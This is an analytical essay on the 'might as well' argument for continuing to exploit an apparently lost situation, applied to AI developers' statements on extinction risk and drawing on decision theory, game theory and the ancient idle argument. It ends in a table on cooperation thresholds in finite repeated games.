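# Whether it is rational or right to go on exploiting a situation that seems lost

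## The argument and its premises

The "might as well" argument is that, since a bad outcome will come anyway, one may go on benefiting from the activity that contributes to it. A fishing crew uses it to justify fishing a collapsing stock, and the owners of a failing company use it to justify paying themselves one last dividend. Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have said similar things about their own industry, which several of its leaders think could lead to human extinction.

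The subject spans decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when results are uncertain, game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and moral philosophy. The two questions throughout are whether going on is rational, given what the agent wants, and whether it is morally permissible. The answers can differ, and much of the argument's appeal comes from treating the two questions as one.

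### What people in AI have said

The fear in the AI case is that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically everything, and then fail to control it. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, discussed his own part in this in a June 2025 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI*, he had been dragging his feet because he did not want to "make Terminator real". He then concluded that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and said he would "rather be a participant" than watch. A month later, at the launch of xAI's chatbot Grok 4, he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would still like "to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

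Neither remark quite states the argument. Musk thinks the technology is inevitable, but he told the Grok 4 audience that it would most likely be good for humanity, and he has held roughly that position since. eWeek's *Elon Musk's 'AI Nightmares'* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he said he would certainly slow AI down if he could, "but I can't". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that you can "be sad about it or join the club". 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding, and that he thinks the most likely result is great benefit for everyone. He is therefore accepting a risk that he expects to turn out well. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) paraphrased his view as "We might as well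 enjoy the ride", which is much closer to the argument than what he said.

Sam Altman's line is ten years older and much blunter. He ran Y Combinator at the time and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Weinberger (2015) reports in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* that Altman said on stage at an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Here the disaster is the likely outcome and the gain comes before it. But in the same interview Altman said that in Barack Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. This suggests he didn't think the cause was hopeless. Weinberger printed both remarks in a list of highlights, without the conversation around them, so it is hard to tell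 how much Altman was joking.

From outside, warning of extinction while selling shares looks like a contradiction. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that Musk called it absurd for people at two rival AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to speak of a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how much stock they would like.

The "might as well" argument is one way to remove the contradiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They imagine a reader asking why anyone would build superintelligence, since the builders would die too. A cynic might reply that the builders assume someone else will do it if they don't, and "they might as well get rich before they die". Yudkowsky and Soares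 then describe how a researcher who sees the danger might still justify joining OpenAI. If the researcher stays away, OpenAI probably destroys the world anyway, and if OpenAI shut down, Google would do it. Joining brings a six- or seven-figure salary and, if humanity survives, a share in the winning team's power and fame.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this explains only part of what the builders do, and that people who like cynical explanations overrate it. They put more weight on ordinary self-deception and on a culture that has grown used to enormous risks. They note that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 percent and keeps building. They also suspect that many builders don't deeply believe their own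 warnings. They say Altman's line lacks the grief and horror one would expect from someone picturing the deaths of his friends. This is guesswork about other people's minds, as they acknowledge, although they had talked to many of the people concerned before the companies existed. It also doesn't settle whether the argument is any good, since a builder who never thought of the argument could still use it in his defence.

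### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The bad outcome will occur whatever I do.
2. Continuing benefits me or someone else.
3. So continuing adds a benefit and no harm.
4. An act that adds benefit and no harm is rational (or, on another reading, morally permissible).

Conclusion: I may continue.

Premise 1 is stronger than what most people who talk this way believe. The engineer whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe thinks that his own actions don't affect the probability of disaster *much*, which implies only that the effect is small. Let an agent's marginal effect, q, be the amount by which that agent's abstaining lowers the probability of the bad outcome. Premise 1 is true only if q is exactly zero, and a small q can lead to a very different conclusion than a q of zero when the stakes are large.

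The bad outcome also has to be the same one throughout the argument. In September 2026, according to Haberler's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026), Musk responded to talk of AI destroying humanity by joking that we are all going to die one day anyway. That is true, and nobody can prevent it. But people worry about everyone dying early and together, with no one to come after them, and the fact that each of us will die someday is no reason to think that outcome is certain.

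Premise 2 is usually the easiest to establish, though a large salary is worth less to someone who expects little time to spend it. The benefit need not go to the agent. A manager may keep a doomed factory running so that the workers still get their wages.

Step 3 follows from the first two premises only if we also assume that the bad outcome is the only harm continuing could do, and that continuing can't make it come sooner or turn out worse. Suppose the fish stock will collapse whatever the fishing crew does. If the crew's catch brings the collapse forward from five years away to four, every other crew on the coast loses a year's income, and the fact that the stock was going to collapse anyway doesn't justify that loss.

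Premise 4 is really two premises, one about rationality and one about morality. On the rational reading, an act that brings the agent something he wants and takes away nothing he cares about is sensible for him. That is close to a truism, and it holds for selfless people as well as selfish ones, because what a person cares about can include other people. On the moral reading, an act that benefits someone and makes nobody worse off is permissible. Many people reject that. For example, a man might sell his vote for £50 in an election whose result is already certain. Selling may well be rational for him, yet most people would call it wrong, even if they knew how wide the margin was. Someone who judges acts purely by their consequences may see nothing wrong with the sale, or may object that vote-selling does damage over time, which amounts to denying that the sale was harmless.

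The two readings matter because "may" in the conclusion can have either meaning. A speaker can show that continuing serves his interests and leave his listeners, or himself, thinking he has shown that it is all right.

### Two ways of being lost

A situation is *lost for everyone* if the bad outcome will occur whatever anyone does. For example, if the power fails across a whole town on a hot night, nobody can keep the ice cream in the freezer from melting. Eating it now harms nobody, so the "might as well" argument looks perfectly good here on both readings.

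A situation is *lost given the others* if the bad outcome will occur whatever this agent does, because of what the others will do, though all of them together could prevent it. Suppose hundreds of people a day cut across the corner of a lawn and have worn a muddy track into it. The grass won't grow back if only one person walks round by the path, but it would grow back by summer if they all did. Each of them can truthfully say that the lawn is lost whatever he does, even though he is one of the people wearing it away.

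To a single walker the two cases feel alike, and "it's going to happen anyway" fits both. They differ in what could still be done. Talking to the other walkers or putting up a fence might save the lawn, but the neighbours can't refreeze the ice cream by cooperating. When Musk says that AI is coming whether he builds it or not, or an engineer says that Google would do what OpenAI didn't, they are making a claim about the other builders. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional on what builders do. If nobody built it, that particular disaster would not happen. So even on their very dark view, the situation is at worst lost given what the others do.

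### Reasoning that resembles it

An ice hockey coach who is a goal down with a minute left will often replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. He thinks defeat is likely but not certain, and he takes the risk because it improves his chances of avoiding it. Someone making the "might as well" argument doesn't rely on any hope of avoiding the disaster, since the gain he is after comes whether or not it happens.

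The "might as well" argument also differs from honouring sunk costs. A woman who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive is choosing how to spend the next hour on the basis of money she can't recover. The "might as well" argument depends only on what continuing will bring, so it applies equally to a newcomer who has invested nothing.

People in AI more often say that they join in to make the outcome less bad. Musk gave a reason of this kind when he used his spectator-or-participant line two years before the Y Combinator interview. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) quotes him as saying that a spectator "can't do much to influence the outcome" and that no single company should dominate AI. This reasoning contradicts premise 1, because a participant who can steer the result, perhaps by being safer than his rivals, is not facing an outcome that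 will occur whatever he does. A speaker cannot consistently use both defences, because only one of them assumes that his participation changes the odds.

Someone who makes the "might as well" argument despairs of a situation and also profits from it, while someone who simply gives up only despairs. A campaigner who decides that the climate is past saving and stays at home has given up. If she also buys shares in a coal mine, on the grounds that the coal will burn whoever owns it, she is making the "might as well" argument and gains from what she used to oppose. Her despair may be equally mistaken in both cases.

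### Dominance, equilibrium and two games

The engineer's reasoning is what decision theorists call a dominance argument. A dominant option is better for the agent than the alternative in every possible state of the world. Suppose, for illustration, that surviving is worth 10 to the engineer, and the pay and excitement of working at the lab are worth 1.

| | Everyone dies | Everyone lives |
|---|---|---|
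| Join the lab | 1 | 11 |
| Stay out | 0 | 10 |

Joining is better by 1 in each column, but the engineer can ignore the probability of disaster only if joining doesn't affect it. Suppose joining raised the chance of disaster from 40 to 60 percent. Joining would then be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 on average, and staying out 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so staying out would be the better choice even though it is worse in both columns.

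With these payoffs, staying out is better when q exceeds 0.1, since it gains 10 × q and costs 1. A single engineer's q is surely far below that, so on self-interest alone joining is still better. For an engineer who also counted other people's lives, a much smaller q would be enough to reverse the answer. Premise 1 matters to the argument because the columns can be compared safely if q is zero, but otherwise the gain from staying out has to be multiplied by q and weighed against the cost.

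In a game, the "state of the world" includes the choices of other players, who are also reasoning about what to do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. The standard example is two drivers, A and B, approaching each other on a narrow road. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

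| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. Neither has a dominant option, because the best side depends on which side the other chooses. An equilibrium means only that nobody can do better by changing their choice alone. It is not necessarily a good outcome, since everybody might do better by changing together. Sweden switched its traffic from left to right on a single day in 1967, a change no motorist could have made alone.

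The prisoner's dilemma is the game people most often have in mind when they call a race to disaster rational. Each player can cooperate, which in a race means holding back, or defect, which means pressing on. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

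| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore dominant for A and, by the same reasoning, for B. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives them 1 each when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

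The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. The game has two equilibria, and each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. Swapping the two highest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into a stag hunt.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
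|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now neither player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates, since that would mean getting 3 instead of 5. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to cooperate. If A puts that probability at p, cooperating is worth 5p to A and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A does better to cooperate whenever p is above one third.

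In the bottom right-hand corner of either table, a player can truthfully say that the good outcome is lost given what the other is doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the excuse "they will do it anyway" doesn't explain the player's choice, because he would defect even if he were certain that his partner would cooperate. In the stag hunt, it is his whole reason for defecting, and he would stop if he no longer believed it. One way to tell which game a speaker thinks he is in is to ask whether he would hold back if he knew that the others would. Musk's remark that he would slow AI down if he could is, taken at face value, what a stag hunter would say.

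## What it means for a situation to be lost

Premise 1 of the "might as well" argument is that the bad outcome will occur whatever I do. People often infer this from the weaker belief that the bad outcome will occur. Philosophers have known for over two thousand years that this inference is invalid.

### The idle argument

Cicero set out the classic version of the mistake in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum hosts in Latin with an English translation. Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, you won't recover either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the same argument can be made without fate, if "you will recover" has been true or false from all eternity.

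The patient who stays at home also saves the doctor's fee, which makes his reasoning a small "might as well" argument.

Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, so he needed an answer to the argument that effort is pointless if the outcome is fated. He said that some facts are simple. For example, Socrates may be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does. Other facts are fated together with what they require. Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. If recovery is like Milo's match, then calling the doctor is as much a part of fate as getting well, and the patient recovers because he called.

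Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, argued that if earlier causes produce everything, nothing is in our power. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded, fate can't govern everything. The "might as well" argument doesn't depend on whether he or the Stoics were right. A man who says he may as well go on is choosing between going on and stopping, so he already assumes that this choice is up to him.

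Chrysippus's reply works well against the claim that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, because somebody has to build it, just as somebody has to wrestle Milo. The reply is weaker against a single builder's excuse that others will build it anyway. Milo doesn't need any particular opponent, and if a dozen wrestlers are waiting, each can truthfully say, "Milo will wrestle whether or not I turn up." So the reply shows that the situation isn't lost for the builders as a group, but it may still be lost for each of them, given what the others will do.

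### The air raid

Buller (1995), in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism*, notes that the idle argument was never as popular with critics as an argument for fatalism that Richard Taylor published in 1962, but it has lasted far longer and philosophers still write about it. According to Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, it was very popular in London during the wartime bombing. When the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter, a fatalist tells him that either a bomb is going to kill him or it isn't. If it is, his precautions won't work, and if it isn't, he doesn't need them. Some people applied this to individual bombs, and said that a bomb either had your number on it or didn't.

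Dummett grants the fatalist that if the man is going to survive, there is a sense of "if" in which "if he takes no precautions, he will survive" is true. Logic textbooks use one such sense, in which an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. The man is in fact going to take precautions, so the sentence is true. But Dummett points out that "if he takes no precautions, he will be killed" is also true in that sense, for the same reason. The two sentences are compatible, so the fatalist can't use the first to show that the shelter is useless, since the man may survive because he goes there.

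The case closer to the "might as well" argument is a man who stays in bed and is killed by a bomb. It was true all along that the bomb would kill him, and it may also be true that he would have lived if he had gone to the shelter. In the same way, "there will be a disaster" and "I will go on" can both be true of someone who would have prevented the disaster by stopping.

### Why the table can mislead

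The same mistake is easy to make with a table of payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and so decides not to study. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, a draft textbook chapter, assigns values to the outcomes. Passing is worth 20 to the student without studying and 18 with it, while failing is worth −3 without studying and −5 with it. Not studying is better by 2 whether he passes or fails, but the advice not to study is obviously terrible, because studying affects whether he passes.

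Leonard Savage, who wrote one of the founding works of decision theory in 1954, therefore required the states in such a table to be independent of the acts. For cases where they aren't, Richard Jeffrey later proposed weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. Suppose that studying raises the student's chance of passing from 30 to 80 percent. Studying is then worth 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × (−5) = 13.4, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−3) = 3.9.

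Now take someone deciding whether to go on exploiting a situation that looks lost.

| | All is lost | Not lost | Chance that all is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 11 | 90% |
| Abstain | 0 | 10 | 70% |

Exploiting is better by 1 in both columns of payoffs. But exploiting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 on average, while abstaining is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. So the agent should abstain, even though he will probably lose everything either way.

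Considering an act's effects doesn't always favour restraint. Titelbaum retells an example of Jeffrey's in which a country is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will copy it. Disarming is better if there is a war (−50 against −100) and better if there is peace (50 against 0), so disarming seems the better choice. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10 percent if both sides arm and 80 percent if they don't. Arming then has an expected value of −10, and disarming −30.

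Philosophers also disagree about what "independent" should mean. Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that in causal decision theory, a state is independent of an act if the act doesn't help to cause it, while in evidential decision theory, it is independent if the act isn't evidence for it. Titelbaum illustrates the difference with a man at a bar who is considering a third cocktail. People with addictive personalities tend to order third cocktails and to become smokers, so ordering one would be evidence that he will become a smoker. But his genes have already settled his personality and the drink can't change it, so he "might as well enjoy the drink". This "might as well" argument works, at least if "independent" is understood causally.

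The dispute matters for a builder who thinks much as his rivals do, because his stopping may be good evidence that they are stopping too, even if he has no influence on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, in which each player's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's. It still recommends defecting, because neither twin's choice affects the other's. An evidential decision theorist would disagree, and would see a stronger reason for the builder to stop. In what follows, q counts only what stopping would cause, which makes it harder to show that he should stop.

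### The probability of disaster and the marginal effect

The engineer deciding whether to join an AI lab had the same payoffs as in the table above, but his chance of disaster was 60 percent if he joined and 40 percent if he stayed out. Staying out was again better by exactly 1, even though the overall danger was much lower in his case.

To see why, let p be the probability of disaster if the agent abstains, so that it is p + q if he exploits. Let b be the benefit of exploiting and L the value of what the disaster would destroy. Then

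- exploiting is worth b + (1 − p − q) × L
- abstaining is worth (1 − p) × L

Subtracting the second from the first leaves b − q × L. The probability p cancels out, and the break-even rule is that exploiting is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds q times the loss. In both examples q is 0.2 and the loss is 10, so abstaining gains 2 and gives up a benefit of 1.

The rule assumes that the benefit is worth the same to the agent whether or not the disaster happens. If money is worth less to someone who won't live to spend it, a higher p makes exploiting less attractive.

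Someone who is 99 percent sure of disaster may still have a large q. Suppose a caretaker is 99 percent sure that a dam will burst tonight, because only he can open the sluice and he has decided to go to the pub. His q could be almost 0.99. Dummett points out that we know about the future in two ways, by predicting it from causes and by intending to bring it about. The caretaker's forecast depends mostly on his own intention, so it isn't evidence that the dam is beyond saving. Similarly, a founder who predicts that the industry will build something dangerous is partly predicting his own actions.

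Near-certainty does limit q if the estimate already assumes that the agent stops. If the dam is 99 percent likely to burst even with the sluice open, opening the sluice can lower the risk by at most one percentage point. For a loss of 10, that reduction is worth at most 0.1, so exploiting for a benefit of 1 is worthwhile. If there is a town below the dam, the same reduction is worth far more than an evening in the pub.

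### Eight lives or one cent

Suppose an agent's q is one in a billion and the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. Abstaining then saves 8 lives in expectation (8,000,000,000 × 0.000000001).

An agent who values only his own life gets a very different answer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. At that rate, lowering his own risk by one in a billion is worth one cent to the agent, so he should exploit if doing so pays him two cents.

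An engineer is offered $1 million for a job. If he values only his own life, at $10 million, the offer is worth taking unless his q is above one in ten. (That threshold is probably too high, since the $10 million figure comes from small risks and few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million.) If he values every life at $10 million, the offer is worth taking only if his q is below one in eighty billion. If his q is between those two figures, taking the job is rational for a selfish engineer but indefensible for one who values other people's lives as much as his own.

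Selfish people could still want everyone to stop. If stopping together lowered each person's risk of death by one percentage point, it would be worth $100,000 to each of them, which Jones points out is more than a year's GDP per person. A selfish voter would then have good reason to support a law requiring everyone to stop, but for a selfish engineer deciding alone, with a q of one in a billion, stopping would still be worth only a cent.

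It is not clear that calculations like this can be trusted. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that releasing a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cause 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Yet he won't declare the release wrong on that basis alone. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes is the method of Pascal's Wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration, and decision theorists still disagree about when the method is legitimate. If the stakes are large enough, then by the same method crossing the street would be wrong, because it has some minuscule chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

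One could rescue premise 1 by rounding very small values of q down to zero, but many people doing this can together ignore a large risk. Suppose that 10,000 engineers contribute equally to raising the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Each then has a q of one in 100,000, which is about the size of risk that people ignore every day but here amounts to 80,000 expected deaths per engineer. If all the engineers ignore their share, they jointly ignore a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

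These figures are only illustrations. Nobody has measured an engineer's q, and it depends heavily on whether someone equally good would have taken the job instead.

Small risks also add up when a choice is repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and he puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. A developer who did so could find every release acceptable even as the total risk grew. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the thirty-fifth.

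### Losses have sizes and dates

Even if q is exactly zero, step 3 of the argument, that continuing adds no harm, can still be false, because continuing may make the loss larger or sooner, as it did with the fishing crew. "It will be lost in any case" is therefore ambiguous. The speaker may or may not mean that the loss will be just as large and come just as soon.

Suppose an engineer can't affect whether AI kills everyone, but his work makes it happen one second sooner. Eight billion people each lose a second, which adds up to about 250 years of human life. Some philosophers would deny that losses this small add up to anything serious, because no single person loses enough to complain about, but that reasoning wouldn't apply if each person lost a month.

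Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a case in which the size of the loss matters. You are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she falls now she will break a few bones, and if she falls from higher up she may die. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that you shouldn't give her the chalk.

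Cappelen and colleagues then apply this to AI. Suppose an AI system is certain to fail badly at some point, that its failure will be worse the more powerful it is, and that safety measures will delay the first failure until it is more powerful. On those assumptions, the safety measures do harm. They present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone will accept, but they think the conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid.

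Suppose a shopkeeper at the foot of the cliff sells chalk for £5. He reasons that the climber will fall whatever he does and that he would like the £5, so he might as well sell her the chalk. Both of his premises are true, but the sale may kill her. Because she is certain to fall, he has a reason to refuse a sale that would be fine with an ordinary climber.

The case works better against the shopkeeper than against AI safety. Its first assumption is that she will fall whatever anyone does, which rules out talking her down even though she is only four feet up. On the forum LessWrong, a reader who had skimmed the paper objected, under *ai safety a climb to armageddon*, that the main safety measure people are arguing for is to pause or halt development. That is much more like stopping the climb than handing her chalk. The objection seems right, but it limits the argument more than it refutes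 it. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research among the policies that might follow from the argument.

There is a further problem if the damage can only get so bad. Cappelen and colleagues admit in a footnote that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher can't make the fall any worse. They doubt that this applies to AI, which might do worse things than kill everyone. But if killing everyone is the worst that can happen, and even the first failure would do that, the advice reverses. Chalk would then give a doomed climber a few more minutes of life without making her fall any worse, and a safety measure that delayed the disaster by a year would give everyone another year of life.

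They also consider someone who thinks we are already past the point of no return. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you cared only about making the first attack as small as possible, you would let him destroy the village, because otherwise the first attack would be on the town. That is clearly wrong, since the 430,000 other deaths are no reason to let 2,000 more people die.

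Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist but doubt that AI is so simple. They think no one can be sure of an AI apocalypse, since a superintelligence might ignore us as we ignore ants. A small early disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one, while a good safety record might attract investment and bring the final disaster forward. These possibilities do make it harder to know which acts do good. But the "might as well" argument requires that going on do no harm at all, and uncertainty about what an act will do doesn't show that it will do nothing.

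### Judging that it is lost while profiting from it

Premise 1 and step 3 together require a judgement that stopping would not affect whether the disaster happens, when it happens or how bad it is. That judgement may be unreliable when it comes from someone who is making money by going on.

Experiments on self-serving beliefs suggest some caution. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the file of a lawsuit over a road accident and assigned them to the plaintiff's side or the defendant's. They asked everyone to predict what a judge would award, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs predicted considerably higher awards than the defendants, although all had read the same file. When participants learned which side they were on only after reading it, the gap shrank by more than half. The bias seems to have affected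 how participants read the evidence, which would make it hard for them to notice.

In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues studied something closer to the excuse that other people will do it anyway. One player could take tokens from a second player, who could accept a side payment at the first player's expense. Some of the first players could take a lot and others only a little. Those who could take more did so, and they were also more likely to believe that the people they were taking from would act corruptly.

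Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, studied how people react to the risk that a donation will achieve nothing. Participants minded that risk much more when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was a safer sum for the charity. Their behavior is uncomfortably similar to that of an engineer who turns down a small chance of preventing a disaster because the attempt will probably fail.

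All of these experiments used modest sums of money and none involved a catastrophe, so we can't use them to measure how far a particular executive's judgement is off. But they do suggest which of his beliefs are likely to be biased. A person who profits from a dangerous activity can live comfortably with the belief that the danger is small, or that it is large and out of his hands. It is less comfortable to believe that the danger is large and depends partly on him. So we should expect the bias to affect his estimate of q more than his estimate of p, and a company head who speaks openly about a high chance of extinction may still be fooling himself about his own part in it. Häggström thinks that the leaders of the big AI companies know the risk perfectly well, and that they keep going partly because they think someone else would do it anyway. He admits that it is risky to guess at other people's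 psychology.

A fisherman with a loan to pay off may still be right that the stock is finished, but a biologist with no financial stake in fishing would be a better person to ask. It also helps to know whether the fisherman came to his view before or after he bought his boat. A mistaken judgement is serious, partly because a widespread belief that all is lost can help to cause the loss.

Another check is to compare what a person says about his influence when he gains from having some with what he says at other times. An engineer may negotiate his salary by saying that hardly anyone else can do the work, and then tell his friends that it would make no difference if he left. Both claims could be true if his leaving would badly hurt his employer but a rival lab would quickly make up the lost ground. But he would need some evidence about the rival lab, and we can ask whether he ever looked for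 any.

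## How an approaching end changes what is rational

If the fisherman is right that the stock may not last much longer, he often does have a reason to take more now. People cooperate partly because they expect to meet again, and they look after a resource partly because they expect to go on using it, so restraint gets harder to justify as the end gets closer. This is the best formal case for the "might as well" argument. Economists have worked out how near the end has to be, and who has to bear the loss, for continuing to exploit the resource to be rational.

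### Cooperating when there may be no next round

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), defecting is the dominant strategy. But if two people play repeatedly, defecting in one round may lower a player's payoffs in later rounds.

The simplest way to make him pay is permanent retaliation. B cooperates until A defects, and from then on B defects in every round. Let δ be A's discount factor, meaning the value to him today of one point that arrives next round. If A always cooperates, he gets R in every round, which is worth

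R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If A defects straight away, he gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A player's discount factor of 0.9 is well above that, so cooperating is worth 30 to him and defecting only 14.

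If the game has a hazard rate h, meaning a chance h of ending after each round it reaches, A values a point next round at δ × (1 − h), because he can earn it only if there is a next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation needs 0.9 × (1 − h) to be at least 0.5, so it fails once h exceeds about 44 percent. Two players who would have cooperated indefinitely will then betray each other without having become any greedier.

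A hazard of 44 percent a round is very high, as the game then lasts little more than two rounds on average. Two firms that deal with each other once a year might instead see a 10 percent chance each year that their industry will disappear. The industry is 99.5 percent likely to be gone within fifty years, but each firm values next year's payoff at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of this year's, so it still does better to cooperate. The firms can be practically certain of the end and still have no reason to start cheating. Whether cheating pays depends on the chance that the end comes before the other side can respond. If it took four years to find out that a partner had cheated, the same 10 percent annual hazard would be enough to make cheating pay.

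The calculation also assumes that the hazard is the same whatever the players do. At a fixed hazard of 46 percent, defecting is worth 5.95 and cooperating 5.84. But if a defection raised the hazard to 60 percent, defecting would be worth only 5.56, and the players should go on cooperating even though the hazard while they cooperate is still 46 percent.

A discount factor above the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects. In experiments, the game ends after each round with a probability that the players know. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. They estimated that, for one typical set of payoffs, beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round,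 but with experience people learn to exploit each other when that chance is low and to cooperate when it is high. About 49 percent of beginners cooperate in the first round when the chance is roughly one in ten, and 62 percent when it is roughly nine in ten. By their fifteenth game, the figures are 20 and 81 percent.

In these experiments a player may defect because he distrusts his partner. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that reason by having people play against a computer and telling them that it would retaliate permanently. Their payoffs also put the threshold at 0.5. Among students, the first-round cooperation rate rose from 10 to 76 percent as the chance of another round rose from 10 to 70 percent. But only 1 to 3 percent of people, depending on the group, made the best choice every time.

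One of the mistakes, which Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing", is especially relevant here. Many participants began by cooperating and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the current round would be the last. This became more common with experience. But the chance of ending was the same in every round, so if cooperating was worthwhile at the start, it was worthwhile throughout. A trader who thinks a boom must be about to end because it has gone on so long may be making the same mistake. Real hazards can rise over time, but he needs a better reason to think so than the boom's length.

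### When everyone knows the last round

Cooperation looks much harder to sustain if the players know exactly when the game will end. In the last round of a ten-round game, there is no future to protect, so both players defect. Since they will defect in round ten anyway, cooperating in round nine can't earn any goodwill, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so rational, selfish players never cooperate.

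Cooperation unravels by backward induction in a game of a thousand rounds just as it does in a game of ten, but it could survive a 40 percent chance of the game ending after every round. Taken literally, backward induction would apply to almost any human relationship, because the players only need to know some round by which the game must have ended, and nobody lives past 150. Few people behave as this implies, and there is a good reason not to.

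Backward induction requires each player to be sure that the other is rational and selfish, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. A little doubt can make cooperation rational. Suppose A thinks that B either retaliates permanently or always defects, and A is choosing between the same two strategies. In a ten-round game, if B is a retaliator, A gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by always defecting. If B always defects, A gets 9 by cooperating in the first round and 10 by defecting throughout. Cooperating risks 1 point to gain 16, so A should try it if he thinks there is at least a 1 in 17 chance that B is a retaliator, though this threshold is higher in shorter games.

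| Rounds in the game | Lowest chance of a retaliator at which cooperating is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 33% |
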